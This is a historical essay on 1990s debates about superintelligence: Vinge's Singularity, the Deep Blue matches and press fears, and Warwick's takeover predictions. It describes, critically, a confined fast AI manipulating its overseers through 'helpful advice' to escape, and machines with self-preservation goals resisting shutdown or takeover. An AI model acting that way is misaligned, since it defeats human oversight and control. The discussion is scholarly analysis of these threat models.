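Vinge wrote that if the Singularity can happen, it will, even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids the research only ensures that somebody else gets the advantage first.

Vinge's argument about competition is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim that an ultraintelligent machine would not be anyone's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. If so, the country that built one first could not use it as a servant or a weapon, and a government that believed Vinge would have no reason to compete. His argument applies better to the advances in automation leading up to such a machine, because each one helps its owner until the last. Vinge expected the last one to surprise even the people who made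 it, so governments could act sensibly at every step and still reach a result that all of them feared.

Vinge didn't show that a ban on the research would be futile. His argument holds only if nobody can catch or punish a country that cheats, and he didn't discuss inspections or penalties. How well those would work depends on how much equipment the research needs and how easily it can be hidden. Even a ban that a few people broke might delay superhuman intelligence by decades. That should have mattered to Vinge, who admitted that he would be more comfortable if these events were a thousand years away rather than twenty.

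In 1998 he described what an unrestrained race might look like. Two states run military programmes, each convinced that the first to achieve superintelligence wins for good. They spy on each other with ever better technology, and in the few final hours of the contest both take enormous risks. He thought this might be "a real extinction event". That danger is also a strong reason for the two states to seek an agreement, though he didn't say so.

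### Confining a faster mind

Vinge disagreed on the next two points with Eric Drexler, whose book *Engines of Creation* (1986) had made the case for nanotechnology. According to Vinge, Drexler agreed that superhuman intelligences would be available in the near future and that they threatened the human status quo. But Drexler believed people could confine such a machine physically, or build rules into it, and then examine its results and use them safely. Vinge called this Good's ultraintelligent machine "with a dose of caution".

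He replied with a thought experiment in which you are locked in your house, with a limited data link to your masters outside, who think a million times more slowly than you do. Vinge had little doubt that within a few years of your own time you could think of "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free.

At that ratio, a day for the masters is about 2,700 years for the prisoner, an hour is about 114 years, and a minute is almost two years. The "period of years" that Vinge allowed for the escape would last only a few minutes outside, perhaps less time than the masters would need to read the first message. Any plan that relies on a person noticing something odd and thinking it over would give the prisoner centuries to prepare for the conversation.

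But extra time to think doesn't give the prisoner new data from outside. If the masters send 100 words a minute, the prisoner waits about a week of its own time for each word. It can analyse each word exhaustively, but it can't learn facts about the outside world that it hasn't been sent and can't infer from what it has. It also can't run experiments there any faster than the masters carry them out. Vinge's human prisoner has an advantage because he already knows what is outside his house. The masters can also shut off the link, however fast the prisoner thinks.

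The argument is strongest where the masters act on the prisoner's advice. Ignoring the advice would make the prisoner harmless, but the masters would get no benefit from it. Each time they follow it, the prisoner gains some influence outside. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the version for *Whole Earth Review*, leaves out this point. Its prisoner simply thinks of "a way to escape", which makes it sound as if stronger locks would solve the problem.

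Vinge also assumed that a confined machine would want to escape. Readers who imagine being locked in would want to leave, so they attribute the same wish to the machine. A machine might have some other reason to escape, such as being able to do its assigned work better outside, but Vinge would have needed to argue for this separately.

### Rules strict enough to be safe

Drexler's other safeguard was to build rules into the machine's mind, like Asimov's laws. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than its unrestricted rivals, and that human competition would then favour the more dangerous models. This objection applies directly to Moravec's plan to write corporate law into robot companies.

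Some rules reduce a machine's ability more than others. A machine that must ask permission before every action will be slow, and a competitor without that rule will beat it. But owners also want a machine that follows instructions, and one that ignores them is a poor product however clever it is. Vinge treated rules as restraints on a mind with other aims. Good had suggested in 1959 giving machines the aim of serving people, and a machine with that aim would lose little ability by following it. Nobody in 1993 knew how to build such a machine, so this reply to Vinge was hypothetical.

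The objection also depends on the premise of Vinge's argument against a ban, that nobody can restrain the competitors. If governments could enforce a ban, they could presumably enforce a set of rules, and it wouldn't matter that the rules made the machines less capable.

Vinge was fond of the idea of controlling superhuman machines with rules, though he rejected it. He asked his audience to imagine a willing slave with a thousand times their abilities, which could satisfy every safe wish and still have 99.9 per cent of its time free. The result would be a universe that people never really understood, "but filled with benevolent gods". He added that one of his own wishes might be to become one of them. The *Whole Earth Review* version includes his objection to rules but omits this passage.

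### Weak and strong superhumanity

The prisoner in the house is an ordinary human mind running fast. Vinge called this "weak superhumanity" and guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. At a million times normal speed, three weeks would be more than 57,000 years for that mind. A mind with "strong superhumanity" would differ from a human one in the quality of its thought. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of a dog's life, would ever arrive at a human insight. He added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

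Vinge thought most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, but that the strong kind was the better guide to the future. He expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate far faster than speech or writing allows. They could copy and merge parts of themselves, and a self-aware mind could grow or shrink to suit the problem. He suggested that ideas of good and evil might not apply to such beings, because those ideas depend on minds being separate and unchanging, with only limited communication between them.

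Vinge's forecast is hard to assess in moral terms, but he did describe a range of outcomes. He wrote that the human race might become physically extinct. He thought other possibilities might be worse, and asked his audience to consider the different ways people treat animals. Superhuman minds might still need components of about human ability to run devices or do routine work inside a larger mind. Some of these components would have a narrow devotion to their task "that would put them in a mental hospital in our era". They would not be flesh and blood, but they might be the nearest thing to humans left.

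At the other end of the range, humans would become their own successors, and those who chose to stay as they were would be treated kindly, perhaps even given the appearance of being masters. People might live as long as the universe. But Vinge thought a mind of fixed capacity would resemble a tape loop after a few thousand years. To avoid this, it would have to grow, and he wondered what kinship it could then feel with the person it had once been.

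Vinge had little evidence that superior beings might be kind, apart from a "Meta-Golden Rule" that he attributed to I. J. Good: treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. He couldn't find where Good had said it, and asked readers for help in his notes. He reported that most of his friends didn't believe in the rule, because it is hard to say what anyone gains by following it.

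By 1996 Vinge was more hopeful. In *Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?*, an essay for the British national science fiction convention, he argued that people feared the future because they thought of evolution as animals killing one another. Bacteria also compete, but they exchange genes across very different types, so the losers still contribute to later solutions. When a company fails, its knowledge and most of its people usually carry on elsewhere. He expected competition among superhuman minds to be more like this. The comparison applies better to relations among such minds than to their treatment of humans. Companies take over a failed rival's knowledge because it is useful to them, and Vinge gave no reason to think that human knowledge would be useful to superhuman minds.

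### Intelligence amplification

Vinge used the term intelligence amplification for the two routes that improve people through computer networks and interfaces. He thought they were probably much easier than building a machine mind, because human evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He claimed that somebody with a PhD and a good workstation could already get full marks on any written intelligence test. He proposed projects including chess tournaments open to teams of people and computers, better tools for group decisions, and devices that let people use a network away from a desk. He thought the internet was advancing faster than any of these and might lead to the Singularity first.

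Vinge also discussed linking computers directly to the nervous system. A link carrying 100 bits per second would greatly help some stroke victims. One through the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but surgeons would have to place an enormous web of electrodes with great precision. If Landauer was right that people can retain only about 2 bits per second, such a link would not by itself make anyone learn much faster.

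Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification would be clearly safer, since it lets people take part in the change. After reviewing the proposals, he could say only that they might provide more options. One of his informal reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". Millions of years of evolution also make people see competition as deadly, and he thought a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one based "on fang and talon".

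That is a reasonable worry about enhanced humans, but a weak argument for preferring machines. The motives of powerful people are at least familiar, while a mind built from scratch could be gentler or could care about nothing that people value. The point also weakens his case against confinement, because a new mind that might lack the human appetite for competition might also lack the human dislike of captivity.

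### What would have shown that he was wrong

Vinge also tried to imagine the signs that no Singularity was coming. If Penrose's or Searle's arguments against machine minds were correct, or if single neurons compute far more than most people supposed, he expected hardware improvements to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complicated work of chip design. People would have very powerful computers and impressive products, but nothing would ever "wake up". They would probably regard this as a golden age, though it would also be an end of progress, much as the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted in 1969.

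By 1998 Vinge thought software was the most likely obstacle. Moore's law describes the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. His half-serious "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law" held that software's effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of hardware power, so a millionfold improvement in hardware would bring only twice the gain of a thousandfold improvement. In this scenario, large software projects would keep failing, and analysts in 2050 would explain that this had been obvious all along.

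Vinge did not claim that the rule was true, and admitted that he hadn't defined "effectiveness". But he named something to watch for. If programmers went on specifying exactly what each system does, he would bet on Murphy. If they began to get results from very powerful hardware by unpredictable, biological methods, and to describe the best systems in terms suited to animals, the Singularity was probably coming. This is a better test than most in the debate, because it concerns how engineers work and does not require anyone to recognise a superhuman mind. He returned to the subject in 2007 with a talk for the Long Now Foundation, which Vinge lists as *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?*

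### The 1998 exchange on the Extropians list

The economist Robin Hanson thought that conversations about the Singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson explains that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and thirteen did. Good, Minsky, Moravec, Drexler and Stent were invited but did not comment. Vinge replied to each comment, and an open debate ran on the Extropians mailing list from 6 to 20 September.

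Vinge wrote that earlier sceptics had mostly doubted that machines could reach the human level. This group attacked his claim that the future beyond that point is unknowable. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, which Elon University quotes, Vinge had said that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". Hanson replied that any creature with a human level of thought can understand higher levels at least in a general way, if slowly. He complained that the word "unknowable" had become a "mental block" for many intelligent people, and asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who used it to stop discussion.

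Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. He still felt that superhumans would be beyond us, but he increasingly found a more level-headed view plausible. The conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's, with a vastly better organised system beneath it supplying extraordinarily good intuition. He retreated to the milder claim that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable". He also said that if the change came slowly, it would be "a matter of life and death" to speculate about what superhumans are like, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody can know anything about them.

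Hal Finney, a subscriber to the list, took up the comparison between humans and insects in a selection of posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). He pointed out that a butterfly has a crude but useful model of people as large animals best avoided. Lice and cockroaches have thrived alongside humans without understanding them. People might likewise predict some simple things about superhuman minds. This is a good answer to the claim that nothing is predictable, but it offers little hope of controlling such minds, since butterflies have no control over what people do.

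With the milder claim conceded, Hanson (1998) turned to speed in *Singularity*. He observed that most thoughtful people would accept enormous changes over a billion years, whereas Vinge expected them within a few years of the first superhuman machine. In his reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Vinge had supported this timescale only by repeating his comparison between natural selection, human imagination and computer simulation. Hanson took him to mean that progress speeds up as processors do. He objected that economic growth had accelerated greatly over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster over the last century without much acceleration in growth.

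Finney answered that computers might have to pass some threshold before they mattered, because their total power was still small compared with that of all human brains. In a few decades it would be larger, and later perhaps billions of times larger. Hanson granted that this was a plausible way to think about growth, but calculated that the economy might then double every two years, and he wasn't sure that was fast enough for Vinge. Such an economy would grow by about 41 per cent a year, which would overturn most people's lives even if it fell short of a Singularity. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) argued from historical trends that the world economy might switch to much faster growth in about 150 years.

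Hanson also criticised a version of Solomonoff's speed argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky, another of the commentators, had published. He argued that if devoting more intelligence to chip design shortens the doubling time, adding human designers should have shortened it too, and he saw no sign of this. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only to illustrate positive feedback, and that the real process would include better minds as well as faster ones. Damien Sullivan noted that engineers had long used each generation of chips to design the next. He expected this loop to keep producing exponential growth and saw no reason for it to become explosive.

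Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, a message that Hanson forwarded to the list on 16 September, reduced his position to two claims. Superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for another few years, and it would lead to kinds of progress that are less understandable than those of the past. Neither claim concerns speed, but when he ranked the possibilities, he put a "very hard takeoff" (an extremely rapid change) first and expected it to come from computing spread across many small connected devices. He ranked second the possibility that there is no Singularity because people never learn to manage complex software. Intelligence amplification tied for third with a gentle change in which humanity and its machines gradually become one large organism.

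Hanson wrote back, "O.K. Uncle," and concluded that by "singularity" Vinge meant little more than that big changes will come with superhumans, and that Vinge was unwilling to defend his dramatic opinions on the timing. The complaint was largely fair, because much of the alarm in the 1993 paper came from the prospect of a runaway "beyond any hope of control", which depends on how fast the transition happens. Vinge told another commentator, Max More, that a slow transition would be "ever so much safer", and that he hoped for one.

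## Deep Blue's victory in 1997 and the newspapers

Vinge's paper and the Extropians' emails reached a small audience that was already interested. People who had never read a futurist book encountered a version of the same question through two chess matches between the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and the IBM computer Deep Blue. Deep Blue's team included people who had worked on Deep Thought, the Carnegie Mellon machine that Kasparov had beaten easily in 1989.

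Kasparov lost the first game of his February 1996 match against Deep Blue in Philadelphia but won the match 4–2. The rematch ran from 3 to 11 May 1997 in a Manhattan office building, and Deep Blue won it 3½–2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws. No machine had beaten a world champion in a traditional match before, as Weber (1997) reported in *IBM Chess Machine Beats Humanity's Champ* for the New York Times.

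Forecasters had misjudged when a computer would beat the world chess champion. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be champion within a decade, according to *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Spokesman-Review in February 1996. He was thirty years too early. Kasparov had guessed 2010 or never, according to Time's *Kasparov Deep Blue Funk*. A few days after the second match, the computer scientist Drew McDermott admitted in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997) that he had told his students after the first match that computers would need many more years to challenge the best humans.

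### How the machine chose a move

Deep Blue examined its legal moves, the replies to each, the answers to those replies, and so on. It scored the positions at the end of these sequences and worked backwards, assuming each side would choose its best move. Suppose White has two possible moves. After the first, Black can choose between a position worth +3 to White and one worth −2. After the second, Black can choose between +1 and 0. Black will pick −2 in the first case and 0 in the second, so White should play the second move, even though only the first could lead to +3.

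A program can save a great deal of work here. Once it knows that the second move guarantees 0, it can drop the first as soon as it comes across the reply worth −2, and ignore Black's other replies. Researchers worked out these methods in the 1950s, and they were still at the core of every chess program, as Korf (1997) points out in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*

In *Deep Blue* (2001), the designers Campbell, Hoane and Hsu describe how the machine worked. In a three-minute search it examined every line to an average depth of about twelve half-moves, or six moves by each player, and followed sequences of forced replies further. It scored positions on over 8,000 features, such as king safety and pawn structure. The 1997 machine used 480 purpose-built chips and averaged 126 million positions per second in its longer searches, with a peak of 330 million. The 1996 version searched 50 to 100 million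 per second, and Deep Thought about 700,000.

Search speed rose about 180-fold in the nine years from Deep Thought to the 1997 machine. After the 1996 defeat, however, Campbell and colleagues had decided that the machine already searched well enough. They still doubled the number of chips, but spent most of their own time on the scoring function, often to correct particular faults that Kasparov or their consultant, the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, had exposed. Nobody can say how much of the improvement came from speed and how much from chess knowledge that people put in by hand, so the increase in speed offers only uncertain support for forecasts of machine intelligence based on hardware.

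### "The Brain's Last Stand"

The first match received modest coverage compared with the rematch. In *Time*, the columnist Charles Krauthammer called one lost game "species-defining" and complained that the New York Times had put it on page A32. For the rematch, IBM prepared a press room for 90 people and eventually accredited more than 300, according to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* by Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), two computer scientists who specialised in games. In Britain, the result took up almost all of the front page of the *Independent*, and the *Sunday Times* had run three articles the day before, as Keene (1997) noted in *How Kasparov lost*.

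*Newsweek* put the rematch on its cover as "The Brain's Last Stand". Weber opened his report by saying that Deep Blue had "unseated humanity, at least temporarily", as the finest chess player on the planet. In the online magazine *Slate*, Saletan (1997) sorted the reactions of the press and public into twenty arguments, from least to most sophisticated. He ranked "Computers are conquering us" lowest, as the crudest and most common. This was his impression rather than a count, but he had read widely that week, and several of the other arguments on his list are attempts to answer this one.

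Some of the replies resemble what Moravec and Minsky had been saying about mind children, but reach a more cheerful conclusion. Saletan compared the view that people had really won, since they built the machine, to teaching your son to pitch and then watching him win the World Series. Krauthammer's ten-year-old son had told him much the same after the first match. Others thought a contest was the wrong way to picture people and computers. In *What Deep Blue Taught Kasparov*, published in the *Christian Science Monitor*, Arquilla (1997) foresaw a "profound, and yet harmonious" relationship in which they would improve each other's thinking.

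Saletan also noticed a more practical worry, which the talk about the human mind tended to hide. A computer doesn't need to understand jokes or justice to take somebody's job. AT&T had used computers to eliminate 85 per cent of its telephone operators, and nobody had claimed the computers were more intelligent than the operators.

Kasparov did more than any reporter to make the machine seem alive. In *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, a March 1996 article for *Time*, he wrote that during the first game of the first match he could feel, even smell, "a new kind of intelligence across the table". Deep Blue had offered him a pawn, which weakened his position but brought the machine no immediate gain. He thought this was a very human move that no computer would make.

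Kasparov was reassured to learn later that Deep Blue had calculated six moves ahead, to the point where it won the pawn back, so the move was not a real sacrifice. For the rest of the match he avoided positions that gave the machine a definite goal to calculate towards, and found that it then played aimlessly. In *Time* he called its intelligence inefficient and inflexible and thought he had "a few years left", but Deep Blue beat him a little over a year later.

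In the second game of the rematch, Kasparov again kept the position closed so that there was little to calculate, but Deep Blue slowly restricted his pieces until he resigned. He was most disturbed by a quiet bishop move that the machine played when it could have won material at once, and he hinted that a human had intervened. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, Deep Blue had first selected the move that won material, but it searched for about fifteen minutes instead of the usual three and found that Kasparov would get too much in return.

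Analysts on the internet then discovered that Kasparov had resigned a game he could have drawn. The drawing line was slightly too deep for Deep Blue's search to find. Kasparov didn't look for it properly because, he told reporters, he assumed that such a brilliant opponent would have prevented it. Overestimating Deep Blue therefore contributed to his defeat, since the match would have ended 3–3 if he had drawn that game and the others had gone the same way.

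After losing the last game in nineteen moves, Garry Kasparov said, "When I see something that is well beyond my understanding, I'm afraid." Newspapers quoted this as evidence about computers, though it is better evidence about how people behave when they can't tell how capable their opponent is.

### What the win showed about chess

People could take the match as a sign of general machine intelligence because a person who plays chess well can also hold a conversation and learn a new job. It was natural to suppose that a machine with the same skill had gone some way towards the others. Douglas Hofstadter, a professor of computer science at Indiana University, had once guessed in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Davis quotes this guess in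 *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*.

After the first match Hofstadter took this back. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he told the New York Times. "Now, I realize it doesn't." He said Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but a machine could play chess without deep thought, just as an aircraft flies without flapping its wings. The philosopher John Searle likened Deep Blue to a pocket calculator, and *How Hard Is Chess*, an essay published in Time after the rematch, said it had no more of a mind than a flowerpot.

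McDermott used the same comparison with aircraft to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. He wrote that denying that Deep Blue really thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane really flies because its wings don't flap. He treats thinking as the flying, which is the result, while Hofstadter treats it as the flapping, which is one way of getting a result. McDermott argued that any successful explanation of intelligence must break it down into unintelligent steps. The operations of a single neuron look as blind as a chess program's search, and grandmasters who say they aren't aware of a great deal of processing could still be doing it unconsciously.

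McDermott still thought Deep Blue at most a "little bit" intelligent, because it was so narrow. It could win a game but could not recognise a chess piece, pick one up, or talk about the game it had just won. Moravec had noticed this same difference between the tasks people find hard and the tasks they find easy. Narrowness is also a better reason for calm than Hofstadter's, because it can be tested and might shrink. If people instead conclude, each time a machine masters a skill, that the skill never needed thought, then no achievement will ever count as evidence that machines can think.

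Hofstadter was somewhat uneasy too. He still believed that music and literature need a soul, and said it would be "a terrible thing" if a computer produced them at an artistic level. He also thought machines might one day learn from experience and feel as people do.

IBM's public statements were more modest than the headlines. The company said on its website that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence. Korf thought this made sense only if artificial intelligence means copying the way humans think, which most of the field had never required. He suspected that IBM avoided the term for commercial reasons, because the term had become an embarrassment after so many broken promises and IBM saw the matches as marketing. IBM's chief executive, Louis Gerstner, was less modest. Krauthammer quotes him describing the contest as "the world's best chess player vs. Garry Kasparov".

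### From a chess program to loss of control

Krauthammer made the fullest case for alarm in the Washington Examiner's *Be Afraid* (1997). He argued that the second game was the important one, because Deep Blue had played it like a human although its programmers had not tried to imitate human thought. He thought that enough calculation had turned into something like intuition, just as brains had evolved to become complex enough to produce thought and then consciousness, and he saw no reason why silicon should be different. Murray Campbell, one of the designers, had said that nobody could ever know for sure why the machine chose a particular move. Krauthammer concluded that such machines would "grow ever beyond our control, even our understanding".

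The first step is weaker than it looks. The designers spent a year putting human knowledge of quiet positions into the scoring function, so it is less surprising that the machine played them well, even though it wasn't designed to imitate human thought. Chess also suits search unusually well because the rules are exact, both players see the whole board, and the result of a game is unambiguous. This lets a program simulate the consequences of a move perfectly. Vinge's argument about fast simulation depends on this condition, but most of life doesn't meet it, so nobody could have expected Deep Blue's search to work as well in business or war.

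Krauthammer's inference from mystery to loss of control is also flawed. Campbell meant that nobody could trace billions of steps, but chess players could still follow the reasons for a move in outline, as Schaeffer and Plaat did with the bishop. More importantly, Deep Blue could only propose chess moves, and its operators could stop it at any time. An unpredictable machine is dangerous only if it can act on something that matters, or if people have come to rely on it. Krauthammer did not explain how either would happen.

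He also expected progress to take much longer than the futurists did. He allowed decades for a more general intelligence and "perhaps a few centuries" more for self-awareness and a will of its own. Vinge, by contrast, expected superhuman intelligence by 2030.

Schaeffer and Plaat accused the press of inventing a technological monster to play on its audience's fear of the unknown. They thought the match showed only that people had mastered a complex technology well enough to create "the illusion of intelligence". This is a fair judgement of the headlines, but the match did refute the comforting argument that machines can't beat people at a task because it requires some human quality that machines lack. Deep Blue won without understanding chess in Hofstadter's sense, and a machine could likewise be dangerous without having a mind.

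The two matches are also a small warning that a human advantage based on knowing a machine's weaknesses lasts only until somebody fixes them. Kasparov won in 1996 by finding the machine's weaknesses, and its designers fixed many of them over the following year. Weber reported that after the first game of the rematch, Kasparov either couldn't find the remaining weaknesses or couldn't exploit them.

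### How often the press worried about control

Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, tried to measure how common the fear was over thirty years of news coverage rather than in one week's headlines. They searched every article the New York Times published from January 1986 to mid-2016, more than three million in all, and kept the paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", which left just over 8,000.

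Three paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then read each paragraph. They rated its relevance to AI and its optimism, and marked which hopes or fears on a list it expressed. "Loss of control" meant that humans lose control of powerful AI systems, as in the film *Ex Machina* or with Skynet, the fictional defence network in *The Terminator*. The list had separate entries for lost jobs and for a harmful Singularity in which machines replace or kill people. Many writers of the 1990s did not separate losing control from being replaced, as this list does, though workers could easily have marked both for a paragraph on Moravec.

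Fast and Horvitz labelled a paragraph if at least one worker ticked the label. When they checked this rule on a different fear, military uses of AI, about four in five of the labels were correct. Requiring two ticks removed the false labels but missed 41 per cent of the true ones.

They found only 231 mentions of loss of control in the thirty years, fewer than eight a year. AI in general also got little coverage in the 1990s. Its share of the paper's articles fell after 1987 and was lowest in 1995, a year before Kasparov first played Deep Blue. The keywords most closely tied to AI included volcanoes, lasers and science fiction in the early 1990s, and chess, Mars and computer games in the later 1990s. "Doomsday" became one of these keywords only after 2010.

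Worry about losing control of AI grew later. By 2016, the share of AI articles that mentioned it was more than three times its 1980s level. Fast and Horvitz graph the intervening years but do not single out a peak around Deep Blue. Overall AI coverage had also risen steeply from late 2009, so readers in 2016 met the idea far more often than the increased share alone would suggest. Over the thirty years, optimistic articles still outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one.

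These figures don't fit well with how the match is usually remembered. Friedel (2026), who advised Kasparov on computers at the time and saw the excitement up close, writes in *Kasparov on machine intelligence* that the match reshaped global perceptions of AI. Any such change had little lasting effect on how much the New York Times wrote about AI. Its coverage rose sharply only twelve years later.

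However, the method probably undercounts the fear that surrounded Deep Blue. Weber's report on the final game describes a machine unseating humanity in its first sentence and a frightened champion further down, but it never uses the words "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", so the search would have missed it. IBM's reluctance to call its machine artificial intelligence must have made such omissions more common.

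One newspaper also can't represent the whole press, let alone the public. The New York Times had educated readers and cautious editors, and the count leaves out *Newsweek*, *Time*, television and every paper abroad. The count covers what journalists wrote, which may differ from what their readers believed. With so few mentions a year, a handful of articles can change the trend. Fast and Horvitz checked their result against Reddit comments and found a similar trend in worries about control, but only for 2010 to 2015.

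Opinion polls would be a better guide to what people believed, but Fast and Horvitz knew only of recent polls, and of no series going back to the 1990s. In one they cite, published by the British Science Association in 2015, one person in three thought the rise of artificial intelligence was a threat to humanity. It is not known whether as many would have said so in the week Kasparov resigned.

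## Kevin Warwick and Hugo de Garis, engineers who predicted disaster from machines

Two months before Deep Blue beat Kasparov, Kevin Warwick, a British professor who built robots, told the public that machines would soon enslave the human race. Warwick had left school at 16 for an apprenticeship at British Telecom and became a professor at the University of Reading at 32, according to Times Higher Education. He worked in cybernetics, the study of communication and control in people and machines. His best-known robots, the Seven Dwarfs, were small wheeled machines that learned by trial and error to avoid obstacles and follow one another.

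Warwick's forecasts varied considerably. In September 1995 he told the British Association that within fifty years somebody would build a computer to match some human thinking abilities, and that an intelligent "life form" might begin to take over the planet by the end of the twenty-first century (Connor, 1995, *Machines 'could take over planet'*, *Independent*). Eighteen months later, the publisher's description of his *March of the Machines* (1997) credited him with robots that had the brain power of a wasp, said cat-level robots would follow soon, and said that robots could be as intelligent as humans in ten years. This was the shortest of his forecasts, and it comes from a text written to sell the book. In 1999 he gave a figure of twenty to thirty years in *Professor cyborg*, published in the online magazine *Salon*. His Seven Dwarfs robots can't account for changes of this size.

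### From intelligence to domination

Warwick summarised his case in *Come in humans, your time is up* (1997), an article for Times Higher Education that appeared the day after the book. Many animals are stronger or faster than humans, he wrote, so superior intelligence must be the reason humans rule the earth. He argued that machines will become much more intelligent than humans, even if they never think in the same way or become conscious, because they have advantages that brains lack. A network, for example, can spread its decision-making over a wide area. Once such networks control weapons, they may act before people do, and people will depend on them too heavily to switch them off. He concluded that humans must be ready for "a life of slavery" when machines reach about the human level.

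The same article contains a good objection to its first step. Warwick imagined the birth of a superhuman with a thousand times normal brain power, and thought people could probably drop it into the Thames at night with its feet in concrete. If he was right, a huge advantage in intelligence is of little use to a being that is alone and born helpless. Such a being would also need some way to act on the world, and time to establish itself before anyone objected. Warwick partly recognised this when he wrote that networks without physical power would be limited to taking over banking, the stock exchange and trade. This limit is less comforting than he made it sound, because anyone who controlled all three could pay people to do the physical work.

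In *How to Avoid a Robot Takeover*, Whitby and Oliver (2000) tested the argument most directly. They accepted that a takeover was possible but thought it neither inevitable nor probable. Warwick had repeatedly asserted that intelligence is enough to gain power. Whitby and Oliver suspected that academics found this idea flattering, but replied that it is clearly false because the most intelligent or knowledgeable people do not rule human societies.

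Their reply weakens the claim that intelligence is sufficient for dominance, but it is less reassuring about machines. Humans differ from one another in intelligence far less than they differ from cattle, and charm or good connections cannot make up for the larger gap. Still, humans did not come to dominate cattle through individual brain power alone. They also had hands, language, and knowledge accumulated over many generations. Warwick needed to show that machines would acquire equivalents of these, which a faster or larger artificial brain does not automatically bring.

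The policy writer Perri 6 (the numeral is his surname) had tried to show that the idea of a machine takeover was incoherent. Machines would need vast knowledge of the world, sound judgement, and the ability to act together. He argued that they could get the last two only by becoming "machine persons" who took a full part in human society, and that any power they then gained would be ordinary and legitimate. Whitby and Oliver answered that the knowledge would be hard to acquire but not impossible. They also pointed to experiments with programs that play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray. They took the results to suggest that cooperation may be entirely rational, and if so, engineers could program it into machines that share no human culture.

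A. M. Andrew (1999) found a different fault when he reviewed the revised edition, *In the Mind of the Machine*, for the cybernetics journal *Kybernetes*. He pointed out that Warwick mostly equates intelligence with the power to dominate, which makes his argument close to a tautology, because more intelligent machines would then dominate by definition. Warwick also relied on skills such as chess and arithmetic to show that machines were catching up, but those skills are no evidence that a machine is becoming more intelligent in this sense.

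Warwick's critics disagreed about whether he had given the machines a motive. Whitby and Oliver wrote that nearly everybody who predicted a takeover failed to give one, perhaps because they unconsciously projected human ambitions onto machines, and that Warwick cited no factor except intelligence. Andrew, who had read the same edition, reported that the threat would come from machines that people had given a goal of self-preservation, or that had evolved one. He thought it most likely in autonomous weapons and in computer networks that trade on the stock market, which work too fast for people to check each decision. A system with that goal has a reason to stop people from turning it off, but no obvious reason to rule them if they leave it alone.

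Warwick sometimes described machines as if they were proud or resentful people. Before the book came out, he told the journalist Sue Nelson that a machine with human intelligence would decide it didn't want to be ordered around (Nelson 1997, *The rise of robo sapiens*). In the book, he suggested that Deep Blue had let Kasparov win the 1996 match after showing in the first game that it was the better player. John Durant, who reviewed the book for the *New Statesman*, couldn't tell how seriously Warwick meant readers to take this.

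Andrew also questioned whether the contest would be one machine against one brain. Warwick had observed that a brain has little room to grow, while a machine network can expand indefinitely. Andrew replied that a breakaway group of machines would face humans with loyal machines on their side, which made a takeover seem less likely. His reply depends on the loyal machines being about as capable as the breakaway ones and, as with Moravec's robot companies, not having the same fault.

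### Weapons and the off-switch

Warwick asked his readers to imagine a defence system that responds to an attack by launching missiles or pilotless aircraft without human action. If the system is intelligent, he wrote, it might decide to fire before the enemy does, particularly if the enemy has an intelligent system too. He thought the war would become a chess game between machines, "with humans as the pawns".

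The objection about motives is weak here. A system that fires first to win is pursuing the goal its owners gave it, and needs no wish to dominate them. Two such systems could also start a war that neither government wanted, because each would have to allow for the possibility that the other might fire first. But people would have caused this disaster by giving a machine the authority to launch. The scenario doesn't support Warwick's next prediction, that machines would keep the survivors as slaves.

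Warwick expected readers to object that people can always switch a machine off. He replied that a country would leave itself very vulnerable by switching off its military system, and that nobody could switch off the internet because it is too big and people depend on it too much. He concluded that people will lose control of the internet altogether as they give it more intelligence.

The military example is the best part of Warwick's case, because it doesn't require the machine to resist or even to know that the switch exists. Good had worried in 1970 about a machine that would win over its own operators, and later researchers gave reasons why a machine might try to prevent a shutdown. Warwick's operators can press the switch at any time, but they don't because the enemy's machines are still running. Everyone involved could agree that the machines were dangerous and still leave them on, much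 as people in Butler's letter keep tending machines they can no longer live without.

Still, people can be unable to switch a system off without being ruled by it. Nobody could have switched off the internet in 1997, but it didn't rule anyone. People who depend on a system can often repair it, replace it piece by piece, or disconnect the part that misbehaves. Dependence makes any other failure worse because it takes away the easiest remedy. But Warwick still had to explain why the system would start doing things nobody wanted.

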